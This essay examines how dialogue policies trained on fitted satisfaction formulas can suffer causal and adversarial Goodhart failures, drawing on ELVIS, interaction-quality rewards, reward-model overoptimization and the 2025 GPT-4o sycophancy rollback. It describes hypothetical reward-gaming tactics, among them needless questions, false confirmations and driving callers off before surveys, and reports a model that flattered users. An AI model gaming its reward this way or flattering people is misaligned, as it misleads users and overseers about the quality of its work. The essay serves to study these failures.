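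In metric manipulation, the regulator changes only the proxy. A needless yes/no question comes close to this, because it adds an easily recognized answer to the average recognition score but only takes up the caller's time.

A "shared cause intervention" changes the shared cause itself. A developer who overlooks callers' experience and installs a better recognizer is not making one, because experience stays the same. Metric manipulation is the closest of the three cases, although Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of it assumes that changing the proxy does nothing for the goal, and better recognition does help callers somewhat. If the developer overlooks a shared cause but only selects among existing calls, Manheim and Garrabrant do not count the resulting error as causal Goodhart.

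### When a failure counts as adversarial

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second actor, an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. In what Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial misalignment, the agent acts on its own goals, knowing that the regulator will later make choices using the metric. In a cobra effect, the regulator causes the trouble by offering an incentive. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras for the reward. Manheim and Garrabrant write the agent's goal after the incentive as

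G_after = G_before + M

where G_before is what the agent wanted already and M is the regulator's metric.

Suppose a bus company pays a contractor according to predicted satisfaction. The contractor notices that yes/no questions raise the recognition score and adds some to earn more with little work. This is adversarial Goodhart. If the company's own developers had added the same questions because they trusted the satisfaction formula, it would be causal Goodhart, although callers would hear the same thing.

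Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the term "adversarial Goodhart" more loosely. They studied language models trained against a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. They say it occurs when "the policy actively manipulates the proxy", and their definition does not mention separate goals. They did not expect to see it in their experiments because they thought their models were not capable enough.

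Under the stricter definition, a trained dialogue policy probably could not be adversarial. The policy that ELVIS learned is a table listing an action for each of 18 states. It had no goal before training, so G_before is zero and only M remains. Even if M counts as a goal different from the developer's, pursuing it should not be enough to make the policy adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant's regulator also acts on M, because it cannot act on the goal directly, so by that standard every use of an imperfect metric would be adversarial and the category would have no purpose. It makes more sense to treat the policy as the developer's tool, and any needless questions it learns to ask as metric manipulation.

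*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to an earlier version of the four variants, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful. It also notes that this variant is about agents, while the regressional and extremal variants have statistical definitions, though its author came to see this as less of a problem.

Keeping the formula secret might prevent the failure with the contractor, who has to know what the company measures. It would not prevent it with a learning program, which receives a reward after each call and can discover by trial and error what raises it.

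### The cost of confounding alone

The experience example can also show how much harm a confounded weight does when a program optimizes against it. Let a be the improvement in the recognition score and t the reduction in the number of turns, both in standard deviations.

Actual gain in satisfaction = 0.2a + 0.3t

Predicted gain = 0.5a + 0.3t

The program cannot improve both measures without limit. Suppose the total change has length at most 1, so a² + t² ≤ 1. Each further improvement on either measure is then harder than the last. The prediction is highest when a and t are in the same proportion as the weights, which gives a = 0.5/√0.34 = 0.86 and t = 0.3/√0.34 = 0.51.

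| The program maximizes | Change in recognition | Reduction in turns | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fitted formula | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| The causal effects | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The program's predicted gain is 0.58, but its actual gain is 0.33, so the prediction is almost 80% too high. The best possible gain was 0.36, so choosing the wrong mix loses about a tenth of what the program could have achieved. Confounding alone therefore inflates the predicted gain much more than it worsens the choice of mix.

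The program loses so little of the possible gain because the two lists of weights point in similar directions. The angle between them is about 25 degrees, and the program gets a share of the best possible gain equal to the cosine of that angle, 0.90. Even if confounding made the recognition weight so large that the program put all its effort into recognition, it would still gain 0.2, more than half of the maximum.

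This result depends on what the program can change. If each unit of improvement took the same effort for either measure, so that a + t ≤ 1, the program would improve only recognition, for a predicted gain of 0.5 and an actual gain of 0.2. Reducing turns would have gained 0.3, so the error would lose a third of the possible gain. If the only available policies improve one measure at the expense of the other, satisfaction can fall, as it did with the narrow questions in the earlier example. A weight with the wrong sign is more dangerous than an inflated one, because it rewards the program for making that measure worse.

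Gao and colleagues measured a similar difference between predicted and actual gains in text models. Human judgments are expensive, so a large reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, then optimized language models against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. When they generated n answers and kept the one with the highest predicted reward, the large model's score followed the formula

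R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the choice of answers has moved from the original policy, and α and β are constants that they fitted to the results. By this formula the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at d = α/β.

They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. They expected causal Goodhart to behave like regressional Goodhart, where under their assumptions the gain is smaller than predicted but never becomes a loss. In their example, informative answers are both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and a policy can then produce longer answers that are no better. The dialogue example behaves the same way as long as the program can only improve recognition or save turns.

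### Adding a cheap way to raise the score

Real policies can usually do other things as well. Suppose the program can also ask needless yes/no questions. Let e be the effort it puts into them, and let each unit of e raise the recognition score by k without affecting satisfaction. The limit is now a² + t² + e² ≤ 1, and

Predicted gain = 0.5(a + ke) + 0.3t

The actual gain is still 0.2a + 0.3t. The last column of the table gives the actual gain for a program that weights the same two measures by their causal effects, 0.2 and 0.3.

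| Score gained per unit of effort (k) | Predicted gain, fitted weights | Actual gain, fitted weights | Actual gain, causal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1.61 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 5.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

As the questions become more effective at raising the score, the program puts nearly all its effort into them, so the predicted gain grows while the actual gain falls almost to zero. The last column shows that removing the confounding would not prevent this, because the weight of 0.2 is correct for a better recognizer but not for extra yes/no questions.

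Confounding can still determine whether callers end up better or worse off. Suppose k is 3 and each unit of effort on needless questions also adds one unit of turns, which lowers satisfaction by 0.3. With the fitted weights, the program predicts a gain of 1.33, but satisfaction falls by 0.13. With the causal weights, the program still asks some needless questions, but satisfaction rises by 0.09. The inflated fitted weight on recognition makes the questions seem worth many more turns than they are.

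*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes a more general condition under which optimization becomes harmful. It models the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the two. If ξ is normally distributed, the effect is weak. If ξ follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous discrepancies are more common than enormous successes, M and G are negatively correlated among the highest values of M. Actions that take little effort, like the needless questions, could produce such a tail. The predictions for most policies would then have modest errors, but the few policies ranked highest would be there because of huge errors.

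### Ways to raise predicted satisfaction

The best-documented way a dialogue policy could raise its predicted satisfaction is by asking narrower questions. In the 219 training dialogues with ELVIS, the version that told callers what to say had an average recognition score of 0.88, compared with 0.72 for the version that left the initiative to them. The learning program chose the version with the narrower questions, but it wasn't exploiting the formula, because callers also rated that version higher, at 28.9 against 25.0 on a scale from 8 to 40.

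Adding yes/no questions that callers do not need would be different. The counts from the Kyoto bus line show how much this could raise the score, but the line used a fixed policy, so it did not learn to add such questions. The remaining possibilities are also hypothetical.

A policy could disable barge-in. The barge-in rate has a weight of −0.09 in the ELVIS equation, so if the average is one standard deviation above zero, eliminating interruptions would raise predicted satisfaction by 0.09. The gain is small, but it requires changing only one setting. The recognition score might rise too, since in Kyoto the recognizer did much better with callers who waited for the prompt to end. But Walker considered barge-in very important for ELVIS because it lets people interrupt a long email, and the formula doesn't measure how long callers had to listen to messages they did not want.

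A policy could also give false confirmations. In the ELVIS training data, 85% of callers said they had completed their task. If the system persuaded the rest to say so too, average reported completion would rise by 0.42 standard deviations and predicted satisfaction by 0.27 × 0.42 = 0.11. People sometimes accept wrong answers, like the programmer who was satisfied with the wrong password file.

On a public phone line that used ratings as its reward or ignored calls without a completed form, a policy could raise its score by making callers with hard requests hang up before the survey. Suppose 70 callers would give a rating of 4 and 30 callers with hard requests would give a 2, for an average of 3.4. If a new policy makes 20 of those 30 hang up early, the average among the remaining 80 rises to 3.75, although the policy helped nobody. Walker's participants had agreed to fill in a form after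 each call, so ELVIS had little opportunity to learn this strategy.

ELVIS could not have learned the other tricks either. Its program chose only who took the initiative, how to summarize a folder and how to present several matching messages. Walker kept the responses to rejected utterances fixed, so the odd positive weight on rejections could not lead the program to change them. Limiting a system to a short list of sensible actions protects it against bad weights, because a developer would be willing to install any of them anyway.

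### What happened to Walker's email agent

Walker used the fitted formula to score each of the 219 training dialogues, then computed which choices led to the highest scores. The resulting policy took the initiative and asked narrow questions. When several messages matched a request, it summarized them and began reading the first. In folder summaries, it gave both senders and subjects early in the call and only one of the two later. This last rule depended on knowing how far the caller had got with the experiment's tasks, so Walker simplified it before testing to give only one of the two throughout.

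Six people who had never used ELVIS then made 18 calls.

| Measure | Training calls | Test calls |
|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction (8 to 40) | 27.5 | 31.7 |
| Perceived completion | 85% | 94% |
| Recognition score | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Barge-ins per call | 3.7 | 7.8 |
| Rejections as a share of utterances | 5% | 5% |
| Elapsed time (seconds) | 312 | 369 |

Satisfaction rose significantly (p = 0.047) when the policy, which was trained on a fitted formula, was tested on real people, but the formula does not explain the rise. Completion rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which by its weight in the formula should raise satisfaction by 0.07 standard deviations. Recognition and rejections barely changed, and the extra barge-ins should have lowered satisfaction. The actual rise was much larger, at 4.2 points, or about half a standard deviation. This estimate treats all the calls as independent,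 in which case the reported test statistic implies a standard deviation of about 8.5 points.

Most of the improvement must therefore have come from things the formula does not measure, from differences between the two groups of users, or from chance. With only six test users, each rating three calls, chance and differences between people are serious possibilities. The training average was also easy to beat, because ELVIS chose its actions at random during training and many of those calls included poor choices.

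The barge-ins show how a weight can lose its meaning under a new policy. They doubled, yet users were more satisfied. Walker notes that reading the first message straight away is little trouble for users, because they can interrupt if they don't want to hear it. Many of the extra barge-ins were probably made for this convenience rather than out of annoyance. If ELVIS had gone on learning with the same formula, it would have been penalized for them.

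The experiment was not designed to test for confounding. The best evidence that the weights did no harm comes from the training calls, where ELVIS chose between narrow and open questions at random. Callers preferred the narrow questions, so their ratings support the choice the formula led to. Walker could have made that choice without any weights, by comparing the two average ratings. She acknowledges that there were few enough policies that standard experiments could perhaps have tested them.

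Walker gives two reasons for caution about the reward. If the reward had been task completion, the program would have found no difference between the strategies, because users could complete the tasks with any of them. Since all the users were novices, the right formula might also change as people gained experience with the system.

### Later policies trained on estimated satisfaction

In 2008, Verena Rieser and Oliver Lemon also used PARADISE to derive a reward from data. Their ratings came from conversations in which a hidden person played the part of a system that used speech and a screen. They trained a policy with simulated users and then tested it on real ones, who rated it about 10% higher than a policy that imitated the hidden operators. This comparison does not show whether better weights would have produced a better policy.

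PARADISE needs a measure of task success and a questionnaire, and both are hard to obtain on a public phone line. In *Domain-Independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning* (2017), Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues avoided needing either by training on experts' judgments. In simulated experiments, their policies achieved higher estimated satisfaction than policies trained on task success, and completed a similar share of tasks. They also trained a policy with real users for one task.

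Ultes (2020), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, describes how the method works and proposes a better estimator. Three experts went through 200 recorded calls to Pittsburgh's bus information system and rated each call after every turn, from 1 to 5. Ultes calls the median of their ratings the interaction quality, or IQ. A model then learned to estimate IQ from the recognizer's confidence, the share of utterances it recognized, and whether the system was repeating a question or confirming an answer. The reward for a call with T turns is

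R = −T + 5(IQ − 1)

where IQ is the estimate at the end of the call. One point of IQ is worth five turns, so a policy that can raise the estimate by a point with three extra turns earns two more points of reward. On a real phone line, easy yes/no questions might do this by raising the recognizer's average confidence. Ultes's policies had between 16 and 25 actions available, including confirmations. But they learned from simulated users, and if the simulator garbles a "yes" as often as a street name, extra yes/no questions bring no advantage in training.

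Using expert raters removes one confounder, the caller's own generosity, but leaves others. The speech of an experienced caller on a quiet line will be easier to recognize, and the call will also go more smoothly, so the experts will rate it more highly.

The new policies reached higher estimated satisfaction with similar task success, and coped better with noise. The higher satisfaction is weak evidence that people would like the policies, because Ultes measured it with the same kind of estimate that served as the reward, from models trained on the same 200 calls. A policy trained to raise an estimate should raise it whether or not callers would be happier. The users were also simulated, so they had no actual satisfaction to compare with the estimate. Task success, which did not fall, is a more independent check because the estimator had no information about the user's goal.

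The estimators also often predicted the wrong rating. When Ultes tested them on calls they had not seen, the older model was right 44% of the time, averaged across the five ratings, and the new one 54%. The new model was within one point for 94% of ratings. An earlier way of testing had inflated the scores of models of this type to as much as 78%, because parts of the same call appeared in both the training and the test data.

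Related studies have the same limitation. Ultes, Miehle and Minker (2017), in *On the Applicability of a User Satisfaction-based Reward for Dialogue Policy Learning*, found that with simulated users, a reward based on IQ performed as well as or better than one based on task success. Ultes and Maier, in *User Satisfaction Reward Estimation Across Domains*, also report higher estimated satisfaction in simulation. *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?* (2021) estimates IQ from the words of the conversation instead of the recognizer's statistics and uses the estimate in a reward. This might make it harder for a policy to gain from easy questions, but the estimator is trained on the same bus calls, so causes that affect both the dialogue and the ratings can still influence it.

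None of these experiments isolated confounding as the cause of a failure. To do that, researchers would have to train two policies with the same actions and learning method, one using weights from a regression on logged calls and the other using effects measured by experiment. They would then randomly assign real callers to the two policies and compare the ratings.

### A hidden cause in Ashton's simulations

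Ashton's 2020 simulations did isolate the effect of one hidden cause, though in a toy problem without any dialogue. In the version described earlier, a program called DQN learned to press a button that forced a barometer to read high, as if this would bring sunshine. When Ashton trained it with the air pressure visible, it never pressed the button, found the best strategy in all ten runs, and earned an average reward of 5.39 instead of 2.05. Only the visibility of the pressure had changed, so the mistake depended on the common cause being hidden.

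A second experiment made the pressure more likely to stay the same from one period to the next, so the current weather also helped predict the next period's weather. With the pressure hidden, DQN still pressed the button in all ten runs, although in two of them it used the weather to decide when not to. It earned 0.87 on average, compared with 3.58 for A2C, which learned only from its current policy. DQN trained on 100,000 episodes and A2C on 20,000, so too little training is unlikely to explain DQN's result.

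Switching to a program like A2C would not fix a confounded satisfaction formula. The dog in Ashton's simulation was rewarded for actual sunshine, so a program could learn from walks without sun that pressing the button did not work. A dialogue policy trained on a fitted formula is rewarded for the recognition score itself. If the dog were likewise rewarded for a high barometer reading, pressing the button would be the correct solution, and a better learning program would only find it sooner.

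### Thumbs-up feedback in GPT-4o

Training on users' actual ratings avoids fitted weights but can still go wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and noted that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

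OpenAI did not attribute the problem to confounding, and its tests suggest a different explanation. Before the release, it compared the two versions in an A/B test by giving the new one to a small, random share of users, who seemed to like it. Because they were chosen at random, their reaction can't be explained by the new version attracting people who were easier to please. The agreeable answers probably did make users happier with the conversation at the time. OpenAI's mistake was to treat that as a sufficient measure of a good answer, so better estimates of what causes a thumbs-up would not have prevented it.
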